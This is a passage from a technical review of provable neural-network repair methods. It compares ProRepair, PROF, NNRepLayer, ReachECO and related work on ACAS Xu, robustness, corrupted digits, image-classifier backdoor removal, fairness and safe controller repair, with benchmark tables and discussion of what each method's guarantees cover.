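The theorem does not guarantee that ProRepair will return a network. The algorithm stops without a repair when the region has more than 10,000 pieces, and it can fail sooner if it finds no acceptable box of features or if training cannot correct the listed inputs. Such a failure does not show that no repair exists, whereas PRDNN can prove that none exists for the layer it changes. The theorem also puts no limit on drawdown. The training loss measures only how far the faulty inputs are from their targets, so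 ProRepair needs no original training data, but its effect on inputs that the network already handles well has to be measured by experiment.

A method that always found a repair when one existed would have to solve a very hard problem. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers whether changing at most k weights can make a network satisfy a rule over a region. If the new weights come from a finite grid, the problem is in Σ₂, the class mentioned earlier for searches over weights and inputs together. If they can be any real numbers within linear limits, it is in ∃∀ℝ, the class of questions of the form "are there real numbers such that, for all other real numbers, these polynomial conditions hold?" The paper conjectures that each version of the problem is as hard as any problem in its class.

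ProRepair also requires the rule's inputs to fill a box and an acceptable output to satisfy every linear inequality in a list. Rules that allow alternatives, such as properties 2 and 8, don't fit this form unless the developer makes them stricter.

### Property 2 on 36 networks

In its best-known result, ProRepair repaired all 36 ACAS Xu networks to which property 2 applies, taking 0.90 to 20.94 seconds each. APRNN repaired eight of them, in about 20 to 26 seconds each.

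ProRepair was probably tested on a stricter version of Property 2 than the usual one, which says only that "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score. The appendix to Ma and colleagues' paper requires it to have the lowest score, so the network must advise it. This requirement consists of four inequalities, which suits ProRepair. It is also more useful, and any network that meets it satisfies the usual version, apart from exact ties. The stricter version would explain why the test includes all 36 networks when Katz and colleagues had found violations of the usual version in only 35. An example in the paper's main text reverses the inequality, probably by mistake. If the appendix is right, the count of 36 is not directly comparable with the counts for nRepair and SpecRepair.

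A complete verifier did much of the proving. Bound propagation struggles with regions this wide, so the program calls the verifier when the region reaches 100 pieces and again each time the number doubles. The final numbers of pieces fall just above these thresholds:

| Pieces at the end | Networks |
|---|---|
| 22 to 62 | 4 |
| 101 to 142 | 24 |
| 202 to 268 | 5 |
| 413 to 445 | 3 |

This pattern suggests that the complete verifier finished the proof for 32 of the 36 networks. Those proofs are equally valid, but the result is weaker evidence of what ProRepair's own bounds can prove.

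The comparison may also understate what APRNN can do. Ma and colleagues divided the region into more than 500 pieces by hand before running APRNN, and limited each weight change to 5. APRNN failed on the network N2,9, which Tao and colleagues had repaired for five properties at once after dividing the regions into 27,600 pieces. A finer division might have led to more repairs, although the stricter rule may have made some impossible.

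The results table doesn't report accuracy because the ACAS Xu training and test data are not public. Ma and colleagues could have sampled inputs and measured agreement with the original networks, as Bauer-Marquart and colleagues did for SpecRepair. The omission matters because a change to the early layers can affect the advice in every encounter, and a network that always advised "clear of conflict" would satisfy even the stricter rule. SpecRepair once produced a network that provably satisfied property 2 but agreed with the original on only 14.5% of samples.

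### Adding dimensions

The robustness tests do report accuracy. In each one, some pixels of a misclassified image could vary, and the repaired network had to label every resulting image correctly. Ma and colleagues ran 20 repairs for each number of varied pixels.

On MNIST, when fewer than 10 pixels varied by 0.1 each, APRNN reduced accuracy by at most 1.28 points and ProRepair by at most 0.41. With 16 pixels, APRNN reduced accuracy by up to 20.13 points and took more than 12,000 seconds on average. One of its 20 repairs had no solution and another ran out of memory. ProRepair finished every MNIST repair in under a second and maintained the network's accuracy.

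The loss of 20.13 points is the worst case. Tao and colleagues reported a drawdown of less than 1 point for APRNN with the same number of pixels on a network of the same size, but they repaired only one image. There is less doubt about APRNN's running time, because both papers found that it takes more than three hours with 16 pixels.

On CIFAR-10, ProRepair went much further, with a variation of 2/255 per value:

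| Values that can vary | Successful repairs out of 50 | With the simplest interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 49 |
| 60 | 49 | 39 |
| 100 | 48 | 11 |
| 160 | 41 | 0 |

Average accuracy stayed within 0.03 points across these settings. The last column shows how much ProRepair depends on its verifier. When the verifier's bounds are crude, ProRepair keeps splitting the region without reaching a proof. Ma and colleagues say the verifier is the main limit on how far ProRepair scales.

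The ProRepair paper describes 160 dimensions, about 5% of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, as an 18-fold improvement on the state of the art, because APRNN reached nine on this dataset. That comparison leaves out PREPARED, which had already proved repairs for boxes in which every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image could vary, and PatchPro, which had done the same for whole MNIST digits by adding patches.

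ProRepair can also handle input regions in which every pixel of an MNIST digit varies, but only very small ones. When all 784 pixels could vary by 0.001, it succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts. That variation is about a quarter of one step on the 255-step brightness scale of an ordinary image file, and a hundredth of the variation in the 16-pixel test.

### Corrupted digits

Ma and colleagues tested point repair on MNIST-C, a collection of digits with 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, blur and added lines. Each repair covered 100 misclassified images of one kind. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for a network of six layers with 100 units each, averaged over all 15 kinds and for fog alone.

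| | Clean digits, average | Other corrupted digits, average | Clean digits, after fog repair | Other foggy digits | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 96.3 | 75.3 | 96.3 | 23.2 | – |
| ProRepair | 95.6 | 88.1 | 94.5 | 81.9 | 1.6 s |
| PRDNN | 93.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 30.0 | 5.1 s |
| APRNN | 93.4 | 80.3 | 93.7 | 56.2 | 100 s |
| REASSURE | 96.3 | 75.4 | 96.3 | 23.2 | 1,921 s |

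Fog is the more informative case because the network already classified digits well under several of the other corruptions. After repair with ProRepair, the network recognised more than three times as many foggy digits as before, and its accuracy on clean digits fell by less than 2 points.

REASSURE again left accuracy unchanged, and its repairs barely generalised. Its few gains, of at most 0.67 points, came on the mildest corruptions. For those corruptions, the 1,000 images set aside for repair probably contained fewer than the 100 mistakes the test needed. Some of the listed images may therefore have come from the set used to measure generalisation, which would explain the gains.

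### Backdoors

The backdoor tests used larger image classifiers and 50 images carrying the attacker's trigger. The repaired network had to give each image its true label, which is harder than only avoiding the attacker's label. Two of the competing methods, I-REPAIR and SEAM, offer no proof, and both also received 1% of the training data. SEAM trains the network on wrong labels to make it forget, then retrains it on clean data.

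The table gives percentages for two networks trained on CIFAR-10. The trigger is a white square in the corner of the image.

| | ResNet18: listed images corrected | ResNet18: clean images | ResNet18: other triggered images | VGG11: listed images corrected | VGG11: clean images | VGG11: other triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | – | 93.6 | 12.1 | – | 91.5 | 12.4 |
| ProRepair | 100 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 100 | 89.7 | 87.2 |
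| PRDNN | 100 | 92.4 | 36.6 | 100 | 36.6 | 36.0 |
| APRNN | 100 | 92.9 | 30.2 | no repair | – | – |
| SEAM | 96 | 44.0 | 41.3 | 70 | 66.5 | 55.3 |
| I-REPAIR | 78 | 84.8 | 57.0 | 2 | 87.1 | 13.4 |

The main backdoor experiment had 24 such settings, with four datasets and three attacks. ProRepair corrected all 50 images in every setting, in at most 2.3 seconds, and lost 1.9 points of clean accuracy on average. It also gave the right label to about 73% of the other triggered images, ranging from 98% for one attack on traffic signs to 29% for another on CIFAR-100. SEAM never corrected all 50 images. I-REPAIR did so in one setting and corrected none in five others.

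ProRepair also worked on networks with curved activation functions. With GELU, it removed the same white-square backdoor and lost less than 2 points. APRNN had lost 42 points with GELU when repairing foggy digits.

These results assume that the defender has 50 triggered images and knows their true labels. A developer who suspects a backdoor but has never seen the trigger would first have to reconstruct it, as CARE does.

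### Early layers or late ones

Ma and colleagues attribute their results to the choice of which layers to change. The final layers set the boundaries between labels in feature space, so changing them can put many correctly classified inputs on the wrong side. In one backdoor repair, APRNN left every input's features unchanged but lost nearly 40% accuracy, while ProRepair lost 1.5%.

This explanation is incomplete, because training can still move an input's features across a fixed border. The methods also differ in both the layers they change and the procedure they use. ProRepair trains many layers in small steps and stops as soon as the listed inputs are right, while PRDNN and APRNN solve for exact constraints on a few layers. On the large classifiers, memory limits let PRDNN and APRNN change only some rows of a layer's weights. Running ProRepair's training on the final layers would separate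 the effect of the layers from that of the procedure, but the paper's ablation tests do not include this.

Sotoudeh and Thakur had reached the opposite conclusion for photographs. They found that repairing SqueezeNet's later layers consistently lost less accuracy, and suggested concentrating on those layers in ImageNet networks. In their ACAS Xu test, gentle fine-tuning of either of the last two layers corrected all the unlisted counterexamples, while fine-tuning any earlier layer corrected fewer than 10%. In their digit classifier, however, repairing the earlier of two layers did less damage.

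None of this refutes Ma and colleagues, because PRDNN's poor results on early layers may not apply to their kind of method. PRDNN changes a single layer and freezes the activation pattern, whereas ProRepair trains several layers together and lets the pattern change. But in the table above, the late-layer repairs of ResNet18 kept more clean accuracy than ProRepair. ProRepair's clear advantage was generalisation, with about 90% of the other triggered images classified correctly, compared with 30% to 37% for the late-layer repairs.

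The best layer to change may depend on the fault, though no experiment has tested this directly. Fog or a trigger gives an image misleading features, and correcting them in an early layer should help with every similar image. A network that represents an encounter correctly but gives the wrong advice may need changes only near the output.

Training many layers on a few examples can also overfit. In Hsu and colleagues' tests of WARP, which repairs the second-to-last layer of text classifiers, fine-tuning all the layers corrected every listed sentence but generalised worst to new attacks. ProRepair avoided this overfitting on images, but Ma and colleagues did not test it on language models.

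### PROF: the same decision for similar people

Ma and colleagues named fairness as future work, and the same team then addressed it in PROF. PROF requires that two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender, race or age, receive the same decision. It enforces this for 100 listed people and everyone who differs from one of them only in a protected attribute. A looser version also allows small differences in other attributes, such as one working hour per week.

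The method first trains the early layers to give similar people similar features. For each listed person, bound propagation produces a box containing the features of everyone in their group, and training shrinks these boxes while preserving accuracy on up to 500 ordinary examples. This step proves nothing. The proof comes from the last layer, where a mixed-integer solver looks for the smallest weight change that gives each group one decision. For every group, the solver must choose between

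lowest score in the group ≥ 0, or highest score in the group < 0.

PROF thus uses early layers to make the repair easier and the final layer to guarantee it.

Loose bounds again lead to larger repairs. In an example from *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, the final score is 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂, and separate intervals allow both features to reach 14. Both weights would then have to shrink to about 0.036 to keep the score from going negative. But h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs and can't both be 14 at once. Bounds that account for this shared dependence limit the sum of the features to 19.6, so the weights only have to shrink to 0.051. The true maximum of the sum is 16, which would allow weights of 0.0625.

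The tests in the PROF paper covered nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute, using records on income, credit, bank marketing and criminal reoffending.

| | Listed people still treated unfairly | People in the full dataset treated unfairly | Accuracy lost (points) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 9.22% | 10.56% | – | – |
| PROF | 0% | 0.43% | 2.27 | 18 s |
| CARE | 3.33% | 4.54% | 2.37 | 244 s |
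| GRFT | 2.78% | 3.02% | 3.32 | about 1 s |

GRFT is a heuristic method that reduces the difference between a network's outputs for similar people. PROF generalised well beyond the groups on its list, but programs that search for discrimination still found 5% to 16% as many cases as in the original networks. The guarantee covers only the listed groups and requires decisions to be consistent but not necessarily correct, so a network that refused everyone a loan would satisfy it.

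Each listed person adds a yes-or-no choice, so the solver's task can grow exponentially with the number of people listed, but the number of choices doesn't depend on the size of the network. According to the PROF paper, the solving step could be adapted to robustness but the training step could not, because it makes features similar regardless of the correct label.

### Tests by other groups

As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a test of ProRepair. In November, *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* still gave minimal modification, PRDNN, REASSURE and APRNN as its examples of repair with strong formal guarantees.

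The nearest outside test is of a different method, PRoViT, which provably repairs vision transformers by combining fine-tuning with linear programming. *RepTran* (2026) compares it with a new search-based way to repair transformers. The version of PRoViT that uses only linear programming ran out of time on five of nine problems with small photographs. The version that relies on fine-tuning was faster than RepTran but overfitted the listed images. The versions that corrected more mistakes than RepTran either broke more correct behaviour or took much longer. These results come from a competitor, but they show the kind of weakness that a method's own developers may not look for.

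ProRepair's code, data and networks are public, so another group could repeat the ACAS Xu repairs and measure how often the 36 repaired networks give the same advice as the original ones outside property 2's input region.

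## ReachECO: repairing a controller whose mistakes appear later

The ACAS Xu properties each apply to a single output, and none requires the two aircraft to stay apart. Proving that the aircraft stay apart would mean following what happens after each advisory, because a controller's output helps determine its next input. A controller reads the state of a system, such as a car's distance and speed, chooses an action, and reads the changed state a moment later. In this cycle, called a closed loop, a failure can come many steps after the action that caused it.

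ReachECO, the method of *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (November 2026), repairs controllers against failures of this kind.

### A safe state with no way out

One of ReachECO's test problems is a car closing in on another that keeps a constant speed. Let p be the gap in metres and s the closing speed in metres per second. Every tenth of a second, the controller chooses a braking rate a of at most 100 metres per second squared and holds it until the next choice. One step changes the gap and the closing speed to

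p − 0.1s + 0.005a and s − 0.1a.

Under full braking, the car stops within a distance of s²/200. This assumes a braking limit about ten times what real brakes achieve, so the numbers are only illustrative.

The table compares two hypothetical controllers, both starting with a gap of 11 metres and a closing speed of 40. One coasts while the gap exceeds 9 metres and brakes fully otherwise, and the other brakes immediately.

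| Time | Original: gap | Original: closing speed | Original: stopping distance | Braking at once: gap | Braking at once: closing speed | Braking at once: stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 11 | 40 | 8 | 11 | 40 | 8 |
| 0.1 s | 7 | 40 | 8 | 7.5 | 30 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 s | 3.5 | 30 | 4.5 | 5 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.3 s | 1 | 20 | 2 | 3.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 s | −0.5 (collision) | 10 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

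With the original controller, the vehicle has 7 metres left after 0.1 seconds but needs 8 to stop. It crashes even though the controller brakes as hard as it can from then on. Throughout, the controller obeys the sensible-looking rule "brake fully whenever the gap is 9 metres or less", which constrains only single outputs.

The reachable set contains every state the system can get into from its permitted starting states under its controller. The unsafe set contains the failures, which here are all states with a gap below zero. The losing set contains every state from which no sequence of available actions can keep the system out of the unsafe set forever, which here means the states where the gap is too short for the car to stop.

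A controller is safe if its reachable set does not overlap its unsafe set. If the losing set is known, a rule on single outputs is enough, because it can forbid every action that leads into that set. A formula gives the losing set for the car, but computing it exactly takes too long for many systems. No algorithm can compute it in every case for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching.

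### Proofs for samples and for single steps

Two earlier methods repair controllers without following the system over time. NNRepLayer, from *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, changes one layer of a network so that its outputs obey a rule at a finite list of inputs xₙ. It chooses the layer's new weights to minimise

Σ (N(xₙ) − tₙ)² + δ,

where tₙ is the output the training data call for and δ is the largest change to any weight. The rule is a hard constraint: any solution must satisfy it at every listed input to which it applies. Each ReLU after the changed weights gets a yes-or-no variable for each input, so the solver can switch units on and off, which PRDNN cannot do. The same kind of variable handles rules that allow alternatives. The price is a mixed-integer quadratic program, which can take exponential time.

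The test system was a powered lower-leg prosthesis. Its network predicts the ankle angle from recent readings of sensors on the upper and lower leg. Each repair used 150 samples. The table gives the share of violations that each method removed on test samples, averaged over 50 runs.

| Rule | NNRepLayer | Fine-tuning | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ankle angle within fixed limits | 99% | 97% | 98% |
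| limited change from the previous command | 98% | 88% | 98% |
| no harmful combination of thigh and ankle angles | 93% | 72% | 76% |

NNRepLayer clearly outperformed retraining on only one rule, the third. The controller can satisfy that rule by keeping the ankle angle either below or above a forbidden range. On average, NNRepLayer made at most 0.19% of the previously safe test samples unsafe. An able-bodied participant then walked on the prosthesis for ten minutes, and the controller's commands stayed within the limits on angle and rate of change.

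The proof covers only the listed samples. Even the rule about the previous command applies to one output at a time, because the network receives its own recent commands as inputs. The paper's supplement adds a loop with a verifier, which would extend the proof to a whole region if the loop ends. Network size also limits the method. With 256 units per layer, the solver ran for ten hours before the experimenters stopped it and took the best repair found.

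Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, prove more by computing the exact regions of inputs on which a ReLU network breaks a rule. Their program cuts the input region into pieces on which the network is linear, as SyReNN does for PRDNN, and traces the pieces with forbidden outputs back to the inputs. SyReNN handles at most two dimensions because it does not track which corners belong to which faces. Yang and colleagues record this in a table of zeros and ones for each piece, which let them analyse collision-avoidance networks with five inputs.

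The corners of the faulty pieces, where the violations are worst, become new training examples, each paired with the nearest acceptable output. Retraining moves the pieces, so the analysis must be repeated. The loop stops once no faulty region remains and performance is high enough, but like other retraining loops, it may never stop. Each unit can also double the number of pieces, although a quick check that discards safe pieces early made the analysis about five times faster.

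Yang and colleagues applied this to HorizontalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu with public training data, and to a simulated rocket lander. The lander's network was trained by reinforcement learning, meaning it learned by trial and error to earn a high reward. To repair it, they started practice landings from the corners of the faulty regions and penalised unsafe actions. They report that every repair succeeded with negligible loss of performance.

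Their proof covers every state in the rule's region, but only for a single step. For the lander, it guarantees that the network never chooses a forbidden action in the listed situations. A safe landing depends on whether someone has forbidden the right actions early enough.

### Forward from the start and back from the failure

ReachECO works only on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many rectangular cells and assign one action to each cell. This excludes ordinary ReLU controllers, because their output can vary continuously. The experiments use Differentiable Weightless Controllers, which can be trained by gradient descent but run as circuits of small lookup tables. These controllers round their inputs to a grid, which defines the cells.

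This restriction makes the analysis much easier. Since the action is the same throughout a cell, the verifier only has to bound the system's motion, not a neural network's outputs.

The forward analysis starts with boxes that cover the permitted starting states. For each box and its action, ReachECO computes one box containing every possible state at the next step and another containing every state in between. It then cuts the new boxes along cell borders and repeats the process. A step fails if the states in between overlap the unsafe set, or if the next states overlap the losing set found so far, which may at first be only the unsafe set. If no step fails and the new boxes lie inside the previous ones, the system can never leave them, so the controller is safe for all time.

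The braking example shows what happens after a failure. Treat each box as a single state, and let coasting and full braking be the only actions. The forward analysis reaches gaps of 11, 7, 3.5 and 1 metres, and the next step ends in a collision. ReachECO then works backwards:

- From 1 metre, neither action gives one safe step.
- From 3.5 metres, no pair of actions gives two safe steps.
- From 7 metres, no sequence gives three.
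- From 11 metres, braking four times gives gaps of 7.5, 5, 3.5 and 3 metres, all safe.

The required number of safe steps grows by one with each move back, so that the new plan gets past the moment of the original collision. The original controller already brakes at 7.5 metres and below, so only the action at 11 metres has to change. The search also showed that the states at 7, 3.5 and 1 metres are lost. ReachECO can add them to its known losing set, so later searches can stop when they reach one.

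Real boxes make the search harder because one action can lead from a box into several cells. ReachECO must find an action after which every resulting box also has a safe action, and so on for the required number of steps. This resembles a game in which an opponent chooses the box after each move.

Fixes for different failures can conflict because each cell has only one action. Suppose a cell lies in front of an obstacle, and cars in its left half must steer left while cars in its right half must steer right. ReachECO therefore keeps every safe plan it has found for each failure and passes them all to a constraint solver. The solver tries to assign each cell one action, preferably close to the original, so that every failure is fixed by one of its safe plans. If it can't, ReachECO tries to repair a conflicting failure one step earlier, where a different action might keep the car out of that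 cell. If there is no earlier step, it returns "unknown".

The finished repair is a table of corrections. A small circuit detects the repaired cells and adds the stored correction to the controller's output. It adds zero in all other cells, so the controller's output there is unchanged. REASSURE's patches also affect a thin strip outside the repaired region, where they fade to zero.

### What the theorems require

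The soundness theorem guarantees that if ReachECO returns a controller, no path from the permitted starting states enters the unsafe set within the stated number of steps, or ever, if the computed boxes have stopped spreading. This covers whole trajectories, including the moments between the controller's decisions. The boxes must contain every state the real system could reach, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the equations of motion. The cruise-control test assumes that the car in front never changes speed, so the guarantee no longer applies if that car brakes. When the task is to reach a goal, the proof doesn't cover what happens after the system reaches it.

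ReachECO always terminates if the numbers of cells, actions, starting boxes and steps are finite and the constraint solver always finds a repair when one exists. Each new constraint excludes the controller that has just failed, and there are only finitely many possible controllers. This theorem sets no practical time limit, however, because that number can be enormous. In one of the experiments, the controller has 40,000 cells with nine possible actions in each, which allows 9⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ versions.

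Completeness needs stronger conditions. ReachECO will return a safe controller if the search tries every action and some assignment of actions to the same cells is safe, with ReachECO's own boxes tight enough to prove it. The paper calls such an exhaustive search "largely aspirational" because there can be too many actions. A weaker condition is that the search tries at least the actions of one provably safe controller, which is easy for the car, since always braking is safe. An answer of "unknown" does not prove that no safe controller exists, because the cells may be too coarse, the boxes too loose, or the right action missing from the search.

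### Following a car

The cruise-control experiment used five controllers that crashed in 12% to 33% of simulated runs. The starting region covered about 96% of the states in which the gap is under 100 metres and a closing car can still stop. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for all time. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, probably because each crash had reduced the reward by 2,000 points.

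The table compares ReachECO with the paper's baselines. The last column gives the average change in the action, on a scale from −1 to 1. For methods without a proof, the time covers only the repair.

| Method | Known beforehand | Proof | Time | States with a changed action | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | losing set | yes | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| Retraining, same type of controller | losing set | yes | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 |
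| Retraining, ReLU controller | losing set | yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| REASSURE, ReLU controller | losing set | not possible | 88 s | 1.2% | 0.003 |
| ReachECO, full braking only | unsafe set | yes | 19 s | 12.6% | 0.057 |
| STLGym, ReLU controller | unsafe set | no | 47 s | 41.4% | 0.151 |

The first retraining baseline, adapted from the method of Yang and colleagues, changed almost every action. ReachECO changed 91 cells on average when given the losing set and 153 without it. The paper's claim that ReachECO makes smaller changes than both retraining baselines holds for the share of states changed, but not for the average change, which was the same as for the retrained ReLU controller. REASSURE changed the least, partly because its original network was already safer, but the verifier could not process the patched network.

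The ReLU results also show that properties of whole trajectories can be proved for ordinary networks when the losing set is already known. ReachECO's main advantage is that it does not need the losing set in advance. STLGym, which continues training with a reward based on the smallest gap so far, was given only the unsafe set, and all five of its controllers crashed in at least one simulation.

Finding the losing set during the search takes time. With gaps up to 30 metres and eleven possible actions, repair took 163 seconds when ReachECO did not record lost states, 29 seconds when it did, and 3 seconds when it was given the losing set from the start. With gaps up to 100 metres, it had to plan at least eleven steps ahead, which allows about 285 billion action sequences. The search became feasible only when it was restricted to full braking, a hint that has to come from someone who understands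 the system.

### Docking a spacecraft and steering past obstacles

In Docking2D, a spacecraft must approach a docking point without exceeding a speed limit that falls from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres away to 0.2 at the dock. The analysis covered more than 850 one-second steps. In a 2025 competition for verifying neural controllers, no entrant certified all of a smaller starting region, even for 40 steps.

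| Controller | Safe simulated runs before repair | Cells changed | Time | Reward, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 15 minutes | 3.066 → 3.066 |
| 2 | 100% | 0 | 23 minutes | 2.994 → 2.994 |
| 3 | 75.9% | 3,309 | 65 minutes | 3.003 → 3.060 |

ReachECO proved all three controllers safe until docking. The second needed no repair, yet it had failed in 4.4% of simulated runs that started on a circle 130 metres from the dock. Those failed runs began outside the certified starting region, so the proof does not cover them.

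A repair that changes few cells can still be large. The third controller's patch changes 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total, but needs about 6,400 lookup tables, nearly as many as the controller itself. A simpler scheme that patches every safe cell whose action could lead to a violation, including cells the spacecraft cannot reach, would need at least 120,000 lookup tables.

In Car2D, a car must steer past two rectangular obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, which shows only that its failure rate is probably below 0.3%. The verifier could not prove it safe because the reachable boxes overlapped the unsafe set at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 of the 40,000 cells in 42 seconds, and the repaired controller passed verification. Simulated runs almost never visit some of the changed cells. The original controller may have had rare faults there,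 or the boxes may have been too loose to prove it safe. The paper compares the car's paths before and after repair but reports no reward for this task.

These systems have two to four state variables. The paper names systems with more variables as the main challenge ahead, since each added variable makes both the forward analysis and the search harder.

### An obstacle that appears after deployment

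ReachECO assumes that the unsafe set is known before the repair. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider the case where a new obstacle appears after a controller has been proved safe. They repair both the controller and the proof.

The proof is a barrier certificate, a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

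- B ≤ 0 in every starting state;
- B > 0 in every unsafe state;
- B(next state) ≤ λ·B(current state) outside the unsafe set, for some λ from 0 to 1.

A system that starts with B at or below zero can then never reach a state where B is positive. Each condition concerns at most one step, but together they cover trajectories of any length. In the braking example, "stopping distance minus gap" is a certificate for a controller that always brakes fully. When the car brakes at once, the certificate's value is −3 in every row of the table. Coasting raises it from −3 to 1, which breaks the third condition.

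A new obstacle makes some states unsafe even though B is not positive there. Lv and colleagues draw a box around the obstacle and look for a new certificate inside it, in up to three stages. The first stage reuses a certificate network from an earlier region and changes only its last layer. With the controller fixed, the three conditions are linear in that layer's weights, so a linear program can find the weights. The program imposes the conditions at grid points, with a margin large enough to cover the states in between. If it has no solution, the second stage also adjusts the controller inside the box. The third stage, if needed, trains a new controller and certificate for the box. A final check ensures that the certificates fit together where the system enters or leaves the box.

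ReachECO restored the proof in all 20 cases when five obstacles were added one after another to each of four small benchmarks, including a pendulum. The repair for the first obstacle took between 50 seconds and 16 minutes. Each later repair took between 11 and 86 seconds, usually because the first stage could reuse the previous repair. Retraining everything from scratch succeeded within two hours in only three cases. The reported average speed-up of 17.3 times covers only those three, which had individual speed-ups of about 22, 26 and 3.5 times.

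After five obstacles, the repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward on average than the original. A shield, which checks actions as the system runs and overrides dangerous ones, was slower than repair over 200 runs. On one benchmark with three obstacles, the shield took 573 seconds in total and succeeded in 97% of runs, while the repair took 96 seconds and succeeded in 100%. A shield may still suit obstacles that soon disappear, since the time spent on a repair is worthwhile only if the system keeps meeting the same obstacle.

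This method requires known equations of motion, limits on how fast the controller and the certificate can change, and an obstacle that is either located exactly or enlarged to allow for error in its position. The system must also never jump directly from one repaired box to another. Unlike ReachECO, the method doesn't require one action per cell. The proof covers trajectories of unlimited length, but only at the moments when the controller acts, so a fast-moving system could in principle cross a thin obstacle between two of those moments.
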